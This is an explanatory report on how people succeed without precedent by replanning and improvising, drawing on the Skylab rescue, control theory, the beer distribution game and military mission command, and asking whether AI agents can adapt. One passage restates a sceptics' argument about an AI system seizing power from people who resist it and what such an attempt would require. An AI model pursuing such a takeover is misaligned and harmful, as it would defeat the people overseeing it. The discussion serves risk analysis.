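# How people succeed without precedent by improvising and replanning, and whether AI agents can do the same

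## What does it mean to succeed at something nobody has done before?

Succeeding without precedent means reaching a goal for which nobody has yet worked out a reliable method. Army commanders, company founders and rescue crews sometimes manage this, usually by acting, seeing what happens and changing what they do next rather than by carrying out a finished plan. Some armies have made this habit a doctrine called mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose the method. Research on company founders describes a roughly similar approach called effectuation, in which founders start with the means they have and let their goals take shape along the way. The subject now comes up in artificial intelligence (AI) because companies are building AI systems that pursue long tasks with little supervision and will meet situations nobody prepared them for.

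### The rescue of Skylab

NASA launched Skylab, the first US space station, on 14 May 1973, and a crew of three was to follow the next day. American Spacecraft's *Saving Skylab*, a chapter of NASA's history of the programme, describes how the airstream ripped a thin metal shield off the station's main section, the workshop, about a minute after liftoff. The shield was there to protect the workshop from meteoroids and, more importantly, from the sun's heat. As it tore away, it broke the latches on one of the workshop's two solar wings, which later came off, and jammed the other wing shut. Skylab had lost nearly half its electrical power, and engineers calculated that the temperature inside could reach 77°C.

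Each fault made the other harder to deal with. The solar panels that still worked had to face the sun, but that position also overheated the exposed workshop. Flight controllers tried several angles and settled on a tilt of about 45°, which held the inside near 42°C. The manoeuvres used nitrogen gas that nobody could replace, and by 17 May 23% of it was gone, twice what NASA had expected. NASA delayed the crew's launch by five days, and then by another five.

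Jack Kinzler, who ran a technical workshop division in Houston, used the time to build a sunshade that astronauts could push out through a small airlock and open like an umbrella. His first model was a parachute canopy on telescoping fishing rods, and the version that flew had aluminium rods. The crew reached Skylab on 25 May and tried to pull the jammed wing loose from the open hatch of their Apollo capsule, but failed. The next day they put out the sunshade. It opened wrinkled and covered only about two-thirds of the intended area, but it worked well enough that within three days engineers expected Skylab's workshop to settle near 26°C.

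The power shortage remained. On 7 June Pete Conrad and Joseph Kerwin went outside with a cable cutter on a long pole to cut the metal strap that held the wing down. Colleagues had worked out the procedure in a water tank in Huntsville, Alabama, where the astronaut at the near end of the pole braced his feet against the base of an antenna. On the real station, cable connectors were in the way, and every time Kerwin moved the pole his body swung in the opposite direction. "I can't stabilize myself," he complained, according to Time's *Skylab's Mr. Fixit*.

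Kerwin had been working for more than half an hour when Skylab passed out of radio contact with Houston. In *Oral History Transcript*, Kerwin (2000) recalled that he and Conrad then noticed an eyebolt on the hull, whose purpose they did not know. They ran a spare tether from his suit through the bolt and back, pulled it tight, and found that he could stand firmly against the workshop. He remembered finishing the job two minutes later; according to NASA's history, the crew reported success after ten. Once they had cut the strap and forced a frozen hinge, the wing opened, and by the next day it was producing nearly 7 kilowatts.

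NASA's *50 Years Ago* says the quantity and quality of Skylab's research far exceeded the agency's expectations before launch. NASA is judging its own programme, but the first crew did stay for its full 28 days, and two more crews followed.

### Novelty and its degrees

A situation is novel, in the sense used here, when an assumption behind someone's usual method no longer holds. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for software. It describes a task as an instruction I, an environment E in which the work takes place, and a grader G that checks the result. A novelty replaces E with a changed environment E′ but leaves I and G alone, so the goal and the standard of success stay the same. For example, a solution that saves its output to a certain folder relies on that folder accepting new files, and it fails if the folder becomes read-only.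 Singh and colleagues keep a changed task only if the original solution fails in it and some revised solution works.

The definition fits the position of Skylab's engineers well, except that they had no such assurance that a solution existed. They still wanted a working laboratory in orbit, but they could no longer assume that the workshop would stay cool and have power.

Novelty is therefore relative to the actor and the task. The loss of the shield wrecked the plan for living in the workshop but made no difference to the film in the solar telescopes, which sat in another part of the station.

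Singh and colleagues sort novelties into four kinds by what has changed: what the actor can observe, how it can act, which actions are allowed, or how the surroundings respond. Skylab's crew and controllers faced all four kinds within a month.

- **Observation.** Several gyroscopes overheated and gave false readings, so controllers estimated the station's roll by comparing temperatures on its opposite sides.
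- **Action.** The connectors at the base of the antenna took away Kerwin's foothold.
- **Permission.** A safety review rejected the pointed tips of the cutters after the tools had already left for the launch site, and technicians had to fit blunt ones there.
- **Response.** Some batteries, perhaps weakened by heat, cut out with almost half their charge left, although their designers had meant them to run down to a fifth.

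Novelty also comes in degrees. When the capsule's docking mechanism failed on the first evening, the crew used an emergency procedure that someone had once shown them on the ground but that they had never carried out. The sunshade was more novel, since no procedure existed for shading a space station, but Kinzler made it from known parts and the crew deployed it through an airlock using a method already prepared for an experiment. The jammed wing was the hardest case, because Skylab's designers had never expected anyone to work on that side of the station and had put no handholds there. Even so, NASA describes the cutter as a slightly modified version of a standard tool for power-line workers, and the astronauts had trained for spacewalks elsewhere on the station.

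Most situations that people call new are probably like this, with familiar parts in a strange arrangement. One rescue is not enough to prove that, but it is hard to see how anyone would choose a first move if nothing carried over from earlier experience.

### Risk and uncertainty

People facing something new often ask what the odds are, and sometimes the odds can be known. The economist Frank Knight built a theory of profit on the difference between uncertainty that can be measured, which he called "risk", and the kind that can't, for which he kept the word "uncertainty" (*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, 1921). In the chapter *Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, he argues that knowing the odds makes not knowing the future much less of a problem. A businessman who knows the probability of every outcome can't say how a single venture will end, but over a large number of ventures the losses become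 a predictable expense, which he can add to his prices like any other cost.

A meteoroid strike on Skylab was a risk, and NASA put the chance at about 1 in 100. An agency with a hundred such stations would expect roughly one strike and could prepare for it. NASA did prepare, so the crew could patch holes up to 5 millimetres wide and top up the air.

The attempt on the solar wing was a case of uncertainty. It was the first repair spacewalk, so there were no earlier ones from which to estimate the odds of success. When NASA's managers met on 4 June to decide, they did not know whether the strap was the only thing holding the wing down. They approved the attempt without knowing the odds because it was no more dangerous than other spacewalks, success would bring a great deal of electrical power, and a failure might teach them something for the next try.

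The line between the two can move as people learn. NASA added the shield to the design in 1967, when engineers still knew little about meteoroids, and only later arrived at the figure of 1 in 100. The meteoroid hazard turned out to be small and measurable, but the failure of the shield itself nearly ended the programme. The engineers had given too little thought to that possibility because they presumed that the shield would fit tightly against the hull.

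### Planning, replanning and improvisation

NASA mostly did not improvise the rescue of Skylab, though people often say it did. Using the word so loosely hides a distinction that matters for the rest of this report.

Planning means working out the steps before taking any of them, as NASA and its contractors had spent years doing for Skylab. Replanning means replacing the remaining steps when they no longer fit the situation, while keeping the same goal. NASA and its contractors spent the ten days before the crew's launch replanning, and the work looked much like ordinary planning on a very tight deadline. The Huntsville engineers, who were building a rival sunshade, still held their usual design reviews and structural tests. Replanning also required people with time to think. Eugene Kranz, who headed flight control in Houston, at first had each of his four teams run the station in turn and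 work on solutions between shifts. This broke down within a day or so, and he put two teams on the consoles around the clock and left the other two to support the planning.

Moorman and Miner (1998), in *Organizational improvisation and organizational memory*, define improvisation as the degree to which composition (deciding what to do) and execution (doing it) converge in time. Their article on how firms develop new products, *The Convergence of Planning and Execution*, contrasts improvisation with the usual assumption in marketing that a firm studies its situation, draws up a plan and then carries it out. *Developing improvisation skills* (Mannucci, Orazi and De Valck, 2021), a study of live-action role-players, uses a stricter wording, in which planning and execution happen at the same time.

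Moorman and Miner's version is more useful for comparing cases because it treats improvisation as a matter of degree. Kinzler began designing his parasol on 15 May and the crew opened it on 26 May, a gap of eleven days. For the tether and the eyebolt, the gap was minutes. The parasol falls between a textbook engineering project and Kerwin's tether, because its makers often built a part that looked likely to work and drew up the detailed design afterwards.

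Improvisation took up a tiny share of the rescue's time, but the spacewalk would probably have failed without it. Three weeks of careful replanning had brought Kerwin to the spot where he needed to improvise, and he had a spare tether with him because someone had thought the crew might want one.

### Feedback and local judgment

Replanning and improvisation both depend on feedback, which is information about an action's effect that arrives in time to change the next action. The controllers who tilted Skylab towards the sun had plenty of feedback. They changed the angle, read the temperatures and power output, and changed the angle again. Instruments had also recorded a sideways jolt about a minute after liftoff, but engineers found it only after the station was in orbit. The data helped them explain the accident but came too late to affect the launch.

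Feedback does not reach everyone equally, and local judgment means deciding on the spot with information that those above do not have. Kerwin's tether is one example, and his oral history contains a less dramatic but clearer one. The crew had to exercise on a stationary bicycle, wearing a harness that engineers had designed on the ground. In weightlessness the harness cut off the blood supply to their legs. Conrad kept pedalling through the pain and began to have extra heartbeats. The doctors in Houston, who could see the heart trace but could not feel the harness, decided to restrict the crew's exercise. By then the astronauts had thrown the harness away, padded the ceiling with towels to protect their heads, and found that they could pedal as hard as they liked. Conrad explained this to the centre's director in a private call, and the director dropped the restriction.

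The doctors had not been careless, since a worrying heart trace was all they had to go on. And the person on the spot is not always the better judge. When the parasol opened with wrinkles, the crew was disappointed, but the engineers in Houston cheered. They expected the fabric to stretch in the sunlight and knew that even partial cover would cool the workshop considerably.

### AI agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. By itself it only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions and receives the results as it works towards a goal. Singh and colleagues study agents that type commands into a computer, and describe each attempt as a chain of observations, reasoning and actions.

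The software that makes this possible is the harness. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's chosen actions, and determines what the model remembers. In the example of the read-only folder, the harness gives the model the instruction, and the model responds with a command to save a file. The harness runs the command, the computer returns an error message, and the harness adds this feedback to the text the model reads before its next move. The model may then repeat the command, or it may replan on a very small scale by checking the folder's settings, making the folder writable, and then saving the file.

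The model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The instruction, the commands so far and their results all take up space in it. On a long task, the early material eventually stops fitting, and the harness has to drop it, shorten it, or store it in a file where the model can look it up. People also forget things during a project that lasts months, but an agent can lose a fact completely if the harness hasn't kept it.

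Whether AI agents can adapt matters to an argument about the dangers of AI. Some sceptics point out that an AI system trying to do catastrophic harm, for instance by taking power from people who resist it, would have to succeed at something no one has done before. They argue that people manage such things only by adapting as they go, not by making a perfect plan in advance. They conclude that the system, however intelligent, would meet conditions it had not foreseen, and would fail unless it could notice the trouble, find out what had changed and do something else.

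## When does correcting a plan beat perfecting it?

The sceptics' argument depends on how much an actor gains by noticing problems and responding to them. Control engineers, who design devices such as autopilots and boiler thermostats, have a well-developed theory of this, and much of it needs only simple arithmetic.

Engineers call an action open-loop when the actor carries it out regardless of what happens. For example, a heating timer runs the boiler from six to eight every morning, even in a heatwave. Closed-loop action means observing the result, correcting and continuing, as a thermostat does when it switches the boiler off once the room is warm. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems Lecture 8* lists several benefits of closing the loop, two of which matter most in new situations. Feedback counteracts outside disturbances, so a thermostat can still keep the room warm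 if someone leaves a window open. It also makes the result depend less on whether the designer had the right figures, so the thermostat can still work if the builder put in less insulation than the drawings showed.

*Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control*, a paper on software that learns by trial and error, points out, however, that when sensing uses time or other resources, it can be better to take several actions in a row before checking. Walkers do this when they memorise the next few turns and put the map away.

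### A plan with ten steps

A plan can be likely to fail even when each of its steps is likely to work. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each relies on an assumption that has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. If a single failure ruins the plan, its chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Now suppose the plan stays the same, but the actor can repair 70% of failures. Each step succeeds outright 80% of the time, and the actor repairs another 14% (70% of the remaining 20%), for a total of 94%. The chance that all ten steps succeed is then 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%.

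A planner could have reached the same 54% without any repairs by finding and removing 70% of the wrong assumptions before starting. In this model, fixing an error in advance helps exactly as much as fixing it on the way, so the choice depends on which is easier. In familiar work, it is often easier to fix errors in advance because earlier attempts have shown where the plan is weak. In new work, correcting tends to beat perfecting mainly because the planner doesn't know in advance which assumptions are wrong. The planner can expect about two of the ten to be wrong but has to check them all, while someone who starts will find out which ones fail and can concentrate on those.

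Some failures destroy the means of repairing them. If irreversible damage makes a quarter of those repairs impossible, the actor can repair only 52.5% of failures. Each step then succeeds 90.5% of the time, and because the loss applies at every step, the whole plan's chance of success falls to about 37%.

The 70% also covers three abilities. The actor has to notice that something went wrong, find out what, and come up with an alternative that works. An actor who succeeds at each nine times in ten repairs about 73% of failures. At seven times in ten, the actor repairs 34%, and the plan's chance of success drops to about 24%.

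Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied this kind of multiplication to government programmes that need many separate approvals in their book *Implementation*, and it made the success of any programme look like a paradox. Bowen (1982) replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* that officials can persist after a refusal, package several approvals into one decision, build a bandwagon so that one approval encourages the next, or cut the policy down. Allowing for these tactics made her much more optimistic. In the ten-step example, retrying each failed step once, again with an 80% chance, would raise the plan's chance of success from 11% to 66%. Merging the ten steps into five would raise it to 33%.

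Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) raises a more basic objection, that the probabilities in Pressman and Wildavsky's model have no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case. The objection also applies to the ten-step example, since nobody measured the 80% or the 70%. Raising the 80% to 90% more than triples the chance of success without repair, to 35%. The result depends just as much on the assumptions being independent. If all ten rest on a single fact, they hold or fail together, and the plan succeeds 80% of the time without repairs. Repairs may be linked too, because an actor who is baffled by the first failure may well be baffled by the second. The example shows how the ability to repair compounds over a long task, but it doesn't give the odds of any real project.

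### Drift, delay and overcorrection

Many errors push a plan gradually off course rather than stopping it. Suppose that at every step an independent random disturbance, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, shifts the actor's position to one side or the other. Some disturbances cancel out, so the typical error after n steps is σ√n rather than σn. After 25 steps it is 5σ. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) makes the same point about warehouse stock, which follows a random walk if nobody corrects it.

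An actor who sees the error after every step and cancels it before the next is off by only the latest disturbance, so the typical error stays at σ. Usually there is a feedback delay, the time between an action and usable information about its effect. With a delay of d steps, the last d + 1 disturbances are too recent to have been corrected, and the typical error is σ√(d + 1). A delay of three steps therefore gives 2σ. *EECE 574* (Dumont, 2013), a set of lecture slides on adaptive control, derives the general rule. Under the best possible correction, the remaining error consists of the disturbances that arrived during the delay, weighted by how strongly the system carries each one forward, which in this case is in full.

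| Typical error | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5σ | 10σ |
| Full correction, no delay | σ | σ |
| Full correction, delay of 3 steps | 2σ | 2σ |

Better preparation can make disturbances smaller, but to match someone who corrects with a three-step delay, an actor who never corrects would have to shrink every disturbance by 60% for a 25-step task and by 80% for a 100-step task. The advantage of correcting grows with the length of the task and vanishes when the delay is nearly as long as the task. In a 25-step task, for example, correcting with a 24-step delay leaves an error of 5σ, the same as never correcting.

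These figures assume that the actor allows for corrections already under way. When a ship is 10 metres off course and its helmsman orders a 10-metre correction that is delayed by three steps, the next three readings still show the ship 10 metres off. If he orders another 10 metres after each one, the four corrections together put the ship 30 metres off on the other side. The ship then swings to 80 metres off on the original side if he keeps responding to every reading this way, even without wind or current.

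Sterman contrasts hammering a nail with ordering dinner. Hitting the nail until it is flush works well because each blow shows its effect at once. A diner who followed the same rule would order another meal each time the waiter passed until the first one arrived.

Nobody does that in a restaurant, but Sterman found that people do something similar in the Beer Distribution Game, a simulation in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. They pay for unsold stock and twice as much for unfilled orders, and deliveries take weeks. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week five onwards, and nothing else changes. In the 11 games Sterman analysed, orders and stocks swung wildly, and the average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only information the players had.

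The players' main mistake was to give too little weight to what they had already ordered. Sterman estimated that on average they took account of only 34% of the beer on its way to them. The player at one factory ignored it completely and each week ordered about two-thirds of what seemed to be missing. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and its stock later rose from the initial 12 cases to a peak of 69. The best version of the rule made up the entire shortfall every week but also counted every case on order, so reacting strongly was not the problem in itself.

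Experience did not make the cause obvious either. When Sterman asked players afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and they blamed their troubles on the customers. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested whether the swings came from not knowing what demand to expect. They told every player the distribution of demand, and the swings remained. Fu and Gonzalez, of Carnegie Mellon University, found that players improved significantly with repeated practice. The mistake seems to be common but correctable, though repeated practice can't help someone who gets only one attempt.

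Even immediate correction can do harm if errors do not accumulate. An archer whose arrows scatter around the bullseye with standard deviation σ should leave her aim alone. If she adjusts it after every shot to offset the last miss, each arrow has its own error plus the reverse of the previous one, and the scatter grows to σ√2, about 41% wider. An actor should therefore have some reason to think an error will persist before correcting it.

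### Planning several steps and taking one

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, combines planning with closed-loop action. Mattingley, Wang and Boyd (2011) describe how it works in *Automatic Generation of High-Speed Solvers*. The controller looks a fixed number of steps ahead, using its best current estimate for anything uncertain. It finds the sequence of actions that best meets its objective under those estimates, but carries out only the first action. Then it measures the current state, moves the horizon one step forward and plans again. Chemical plants, hybrid cars and supply chains use the method.

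One example is a firm that has to meet fluctuating demand for perishable goods. It can order ahead at a discount or buy at the last minute at a higher price. Each period, the firm forecasts demand, schedules orders for the periods ahead and places only the orders due now. Once it has seen the next period's sales, it revises the rest of the schedule. Because waiting for better information means paying more, the firm orders early what it is fairly sure to need and leaves the rest undecided.

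Mattingley and colleagues call the method a sophisticated heuristic and say it is usually not optimal. It falls short because each round of planning is open-loop, which means it fixes later actions without the information that will be available by then, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, explains. Replanning at every step reduces the resulting loss but doesn't eliminate it. *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (2025) traces the remaining loss to leaving the planner's own later reactions out of the calculation.

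A driver's choice of route shows why a planner should account for the chance to replan. The long road takes 40 minutes. The short road takes 20 but crosses a bridge that is closed half the time, and the driver can see whether it is open five minutes after setting out. If she compares only fixed routes, she rejects the short road because half the time she could not get across. But she can turn back, so the short road takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 50 if it is closed, an average of 35, which makes it worth trying. If she overlooks this and takes the long road, replanning later does not help because she never sees whether the bridge is open.

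Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* that this loss can be very small. The controller they studied ignores random noise when it plans, but makes a new plan from wherever it ends up. If ε is the size of the noise, the controller's expected cost exceeds the best achievable cost by an amount of order ε⁴, so halving the noise cuts the excess to about a sixteenth. In simple cases where they could also compute the theoretically best policy numerically, the replanner did better, because the numerical solution was so sensitive to noise. A related paper, *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), finds that the controller can do nearly as well without replanning at every step, by making small corrections around the existing plan and drawing up a new one only when it has strayed far enough.

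The proof by Mohamed and colleagues requires small noise, smooth behaviour and, above all, a correct model of how the system responds to actions, which an actor in a new situation may lack. If Skylab's controllers had replanned from every new temperature reading using a model in which the heat shield was still in place, they would have kept producing bad plans until somebody changed the model. Replanning deals well with surprises that the model allows for, but when a surprise shows that the model is wrong, the actor has to learn, and that may call for different actions.

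### Acting in order to learn

Some actions are worth taking mainly for what they reveal. Engineers call one form of this sensor management. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes it as the case where an action affects both the state of the system and the quality of later measurements. For example, driving towards the bridge puts the driver where she can see it.

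The general problem is the trade-off between exploring (trying something to learn about it) and exploiting (doing what already seems best). Suppose a known method works 60% of the time. A new one works either 90% or 20% of the time, with equal odds, and to keep things simple, suppose a single trial shows which. On average the new method succeeds 55% of the time, so an actor with one attempt should use the old one. With ten attempts, the old method yields six successes on average, while trying the new one first and then using whichever is better yields about 7.3. A trial is therefore worth more when more attempts remain.

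Correcting a plan works only if the actor can survive a bad trial. Otherwise the first failure leaves no further attempts in which to apply the lesson. One response is to risk only what the actor can bear to lose, which researchers who study company founders call affordable loss.

### When planning in advance wins

Correction loses much of its value when a step is irreversible. Mattingley and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an unexpected disturbance leaves a controller with no action that keeps the system within its limits. The controller can then relax a less important limit, but this isn't guaranteed to bring the system back. A surgeon who has removed the wrong kidney or a rocket crew that has lit a solid-fuel booster has no such option, so checking beforehand is worth far more. Most projects have both reversible and irreversible steps, so it makes sense to check the irreversible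 ones thoroughly and plan the others loosely.

A long feedback delay has a similar effect, because the task may be over before the first useful information comes back. If a probe will take nine years to reach its planet, its designer can't learn much about the landing by launching it. The same problem arises when events happen faster than people can react.

Advance planning also helps when many parties must move together. A country that switches the side of the road it drives on has to set the hour in advance, because it would be dangerous for drivers to improvise. In the beer game, each player's correction created a new disruption for the next player. Customers raised their orders by four cases a week, but after four players had each made corrections that looked sensible, the factory's orders had risen by an average of 28 cases a week at their peak. The rules forbade the players to plan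 together. A shared schedule would probably have reduced the swings, although Sterman's experiment did not test one. Players could also reduce them on their own by keeping track of orders they had placed but not yet received, as one factory did even though its distributor ordered more erratically than most.

Trial and error is less effective against an opponent who learns. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking through a defence. If nothing changes between attempts, three tries give a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. If the defender learns enough from each failure to halve the attacker's chance, three tries give only 45%. An attacker who could raise the odds of the first attempt to 50% by preparing longer and in secret would do better with that single try. But an intelligent opponent also makes the plan more likely to go wrong. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke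 warned that no plan can be relied on beyond first contact with the enemy's main force. Facing such an opponent therefore takes more preparation and more ability to adapt than facing only bad luck.

These conditions can also conflict within one project. A long delay before feedback is a reason to plan carefully, but if the situation is new, the plan may rest on guesses that only feedback could correct. In that case the best use of planning time may be to shorten the delay, for instance by building a cheap model and testing that first. Engineers did this for the Skylab repair by rehearsing it in a water tank in Alabama, where they got answers that they would otherwise have had to wait to get in orbit.

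### Why prepare a plan that you will abandon?

Feedback is useful only when people have an expectation to compare it with, and a plan gives them one. A crew that has written down "the tank should be half full by noon" will notice at noon that it is only a quarter full. Without the plan, they might see the same gauge reading and think nothing of it. A plan that lists its assumptions is even better, because when it fails, people can check the list for the one that was wrong.

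Preparation also secures things that are expensive or impossible to get at short notice. The firm in Mattingley and colleagues' example pays more for goods bought at the last minute, and people who have to improvise may no longer be able to get the tools, skills and contacts they need. Kerwin had a spare tether because of a plan, though the planners had not foreseen how he would use it. The most worthwhile preparation is probably the kind that is useful under many possible plans, such as spare parts, fuel, practice and people who already know each other.

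An old plan is a starting point for the new one. When a receding-horizon controller can't find a workable plan, one remedy Mattingley and colleagues mention is to carry out the next action from the previous plan. Human planners often do something similar by keeping the steps that still make sense and changing the rest, which is faster than starting over. But people who have worked on a plan for months may keep patching it after its central assumption has failed, so they need to decide beforehand what evidence would make them abandon it.

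## How does mission command work, and does it win battles?

A commander at the rear hears late about events at the front, and the situation may change again before his new orders arrive. Mission command reduces this feedback delay by letting subordinates, who are closer to the events, choose how to carry out their tasks. The German name is Auftragstaktik, from *Auftrag*, a task or mission. Many Western armies adopted the idea after the Second World War because they believed it had helped Germany win its early campaigns.

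### From Jena to the drill regulations

Histories of mission command usually start in October 1806, when Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena. In the thesis *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, the Belgian major Rosseels (2012) blames the defeat partly on Prussian generals who could not judge the situation for themselves and act on it. Frederick the Great had built an army that ran on harsh discipline and needed someone of his ability to direct it. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who led the reforms after Jena, set up a school for officers to produce many educated leaders rather than wait for another genius.

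According to Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, those reforms were only a starting point. Relying on the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider for this period, Stahel traces the practice to an order of 16 December 1858, in which Prince William, Prussia's regent, told his generals to oppose premature interference by superiors. The prince was worried about morale as well as efficiency, because officers who never decided anything would stop enjoying their service and would not learn to be independent. Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded an army corps, took up the idea eagerly. He wrote down a story about a staff officer who calmly carried out an order. A general then told the officer that the king had given him his rank so that he would know when to disobey.

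Prussia then fought Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Junior officers often acted without waiting for orders, especially when a neighbouring unit seemed to need help, and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. But some commanders suppressed initiative, and others had trouble getting their subordinates to show any. Just before the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870, General August von Goeben complained that people kept saying nobody should take a step without an order, while he kept telling his generals to act independently.

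German officers argued about mission command for decades. Breech-loading rifles had made it too dangerous to attack in dense columns, so soldiers had to spread out, which made them harder to control from behind. One group, the "normal-tacticians", wanted to drill the whole army in the same formations and firing procedures, because they feared that a modern infantry attack was too complicated for each officer to run in his own way. The field manual of 1888 favored independence, and the word Auftragstaktik appeared in military publications in the following decade. Its supporters prevailed with the drill regulations of 1906, after German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

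### What Moltke said about plans

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, wrote in an 1871 essay that an army's plan cannot reach "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force". He reasoned that a victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past the first battle. People usually quote him as saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. The wording quoted here is from Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell's 1993 translation, as printed on the quotation site WIST.

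Moltke's remark is much weaker than the popular version. *Plans That Survive First Contact* (Garrett, 2000) points out that he was talking about how certain a plan can be, and that he kept making plans throughout his career. He also limited the remark to contact with the enemy's main force, which leaves room for careful planning of everything before that, such as moving an army to the frontier by rail.

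Moltke even warned against abandoning a settled plan for an unprepared one without the most pressing need. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) combines the two remarks into one account, in which senior commanders' planning brings armies to the battlefield in good conditions, and the results of the fighting then determine what those commanders should plan next. This is close to receding-horizon control, except that Moltke's subordinates also did some planning between his rounds of planning.

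### From the order to the action

The commander first works out the intent, a short statement of the purpose and the desired end state. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when their orders no longer fit the situation. Clemens Spohn explained how to write orders for mission command in a German military magazine in 1907. The Tactical Notebook's *Initiative and Obedience* (2026) introduces a new translation of his article.

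In The Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent*, Spohn imagines a regiment that runs into the enemy while marching. Spohn recommends that its commander tell the troops in front, "The advance guard will delay the enemy." Their leader can infer from this that he should keep the enemy busy, avoid a full-scale attack and give the regimental commander time to choose what to do next.

Now suppose the order is to occupy Hill X and engage the enemy from there. The regimental commander thinks the hill is 1,000 metres from the enemy. If it is 1,500 metres away, the advance guard can't open fire without wasting a lot of ammunition. If it is 500 metres away, it is within effective range of the enemy's rifles, and the advance guard will have to attack or retreat, either of which would destroy it. In both cases its leader will have to ignore the order. The order to delay the enemy works at any of these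 distances.

The commander also has to give a task, the necessary resources and some limits. According to Spohn's summary in The Tactical Notebook, the German field regulations of 1900 required an order to contain everything the subordinate needed to act independently, but nothing more. If conditions might change before the order arrived, the commander was to state the aim and leave the means open. Limits reduce that freedom, so they need a reason. For example, a unit that advances too far may be out of reach of help. If a counterattack there is likely and could destroy the unit, Lythgoe thinks the commander should set a line that it must not cross.

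The subordinate then makes a plan and explains it to the commander, which soldiers call briefing back. Rosseels quotes an example from the American Civil War. In 1864 General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could. Grant wrote that he would "leave you free to execute in your own way", but asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied that he would not let side issues distract him and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Grant could tell from this reply that Sherman understood how his campaign was supposed to help the others, which a mere acknowledgment of the order would not have shown.

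During the operation, subordinates act without asking permission for each step, but they keep reporting to their commander. Junior officers sometimes resent the reporting as micromanagement. Lythgoe argues that it makes their freedom safe, because the commander can move other units to support a success or cover a gap only if he knows about it.

A subordinate can depart from the order when the situation has changed so much that the assigned task no longer serves the commander's intent. The subordinate asks the commander first if there is time. Otherwise, the subordinate does what the commander would probably want if he had the same information, and reports it as soon as possible. Subordinates can change the method and sometimes the task, but not the purpose. Companies face the same question of what limits to set when they let AI agents act for them.

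### A sample order

Suppose a brigade is withdrawing westwards, and its commander sends this invented order to Captain Reyes, who leads a company of about 120 soldiers:

> Enemy armoured vehicles will probably reach the river around noon. Our hospital and supply lorries need until 18:00 to get out through Marl, the village 4 km west of the bridge. Keep enemy vehicles from crossing the bridge until then. You will have two anti-tank teams and a section of engineers. Stay on the west bank. Do not destroy the bridge without my permission, because we will need it when we return. Send me your plan by 08:00.

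Reyes sends back a plan to hide the anti-tank teams in buildings near the bridge, and asks what to do if she is about to lose the bridge. The brigade commander, who had not considered this, tells her that she may blow it up in that case.

The order assumes that the bridge is the only place where vehicles can cross. At 13:00 a scout tells Reyes that the river is unusually low after a dry summer and that enemy vehicles are driving through it 3 km to the north. She tries to call the brigade, but the enemy is jamming the radio. Defending the bridge will no longer protect the lorries, because the enemy can reach Marl by another road. Reyes therefore leaves the engineers and a few soldiers at the bridge and takes the rest of the company, with the anti-tank teams, to the junction where the two roads meet outside the village. She sends a messenger to the brigade to explain.

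She has given up most of her original task but is still serving its purpose and has stayed within the limits. If the order had told her only to hold the bridge, she might have held it while the enemy drove past her and caught the lorries.

Reyes is still taking a risk. The brigade commander may already know about the crossing and have sent another company to the junction, in which case Reyes has weakened her position at the bridge for nothing. Reyes may also see a chance to cross the river and attack the vehicles still waiting on the other side, but the order forbids that, perhaps because the brigade's artillery is about to fire there. She can judge the situation at the river better than the commander can, but she knows less about the rest of the brigade.

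### What the method takes for granted

A commander can write a short order only if the reader already knows a great deal. Garrett shows this with American orders from 1944. VII Corps, a force of several divisions, issued a long and prescriptive order for the Normandy landings, and it did not work. The 9th Infantry Division, which fought under the corps, had a similar failure with its first tactical order in July, and issuing four more in three days did not fix the problem. By September the corps needed only two pages, plus annexes and a map overlay, to order a crossing of the river Meuse. The division's order, a single page with an overlay, went out four hours before the attack, and the crossing succeeded.

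For five days before the crossing, intelligence staffs at both headquarters had been sending out detailed reports on the situation. The reports described what the enemy could do and usually avoided predicting what he would do, because wrong predictions had earlier left units unprepared. After three months of continuous fighting, the units also had standard procedures that nobody had to write out. The order therefore had to say little more than who was to do what and why, and how the units fitted together.

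Garrett chose commanders with a record of success, and the German army in September was in retreat and often unprepared, so the shorter orders can't be the only reason for the better results. But they show how much detail in orders shared training and common doctrine can replace. A subordinate who knows how neighbouring units normally behave can reasonably guess what they are doing even when the radio fails.

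Training for mission command has to start early. Česūnas, who works at Lithuania's military academy, writes in *Auftragstaktik* that for more than twenty years its cadets memorised manuals and repeated them in examinations, with no need to make quick decisions. The emphasis changed only five to ten years before he wrote. An officer trained in the old way would probably find it hard to improvise when a new doctrine required it.

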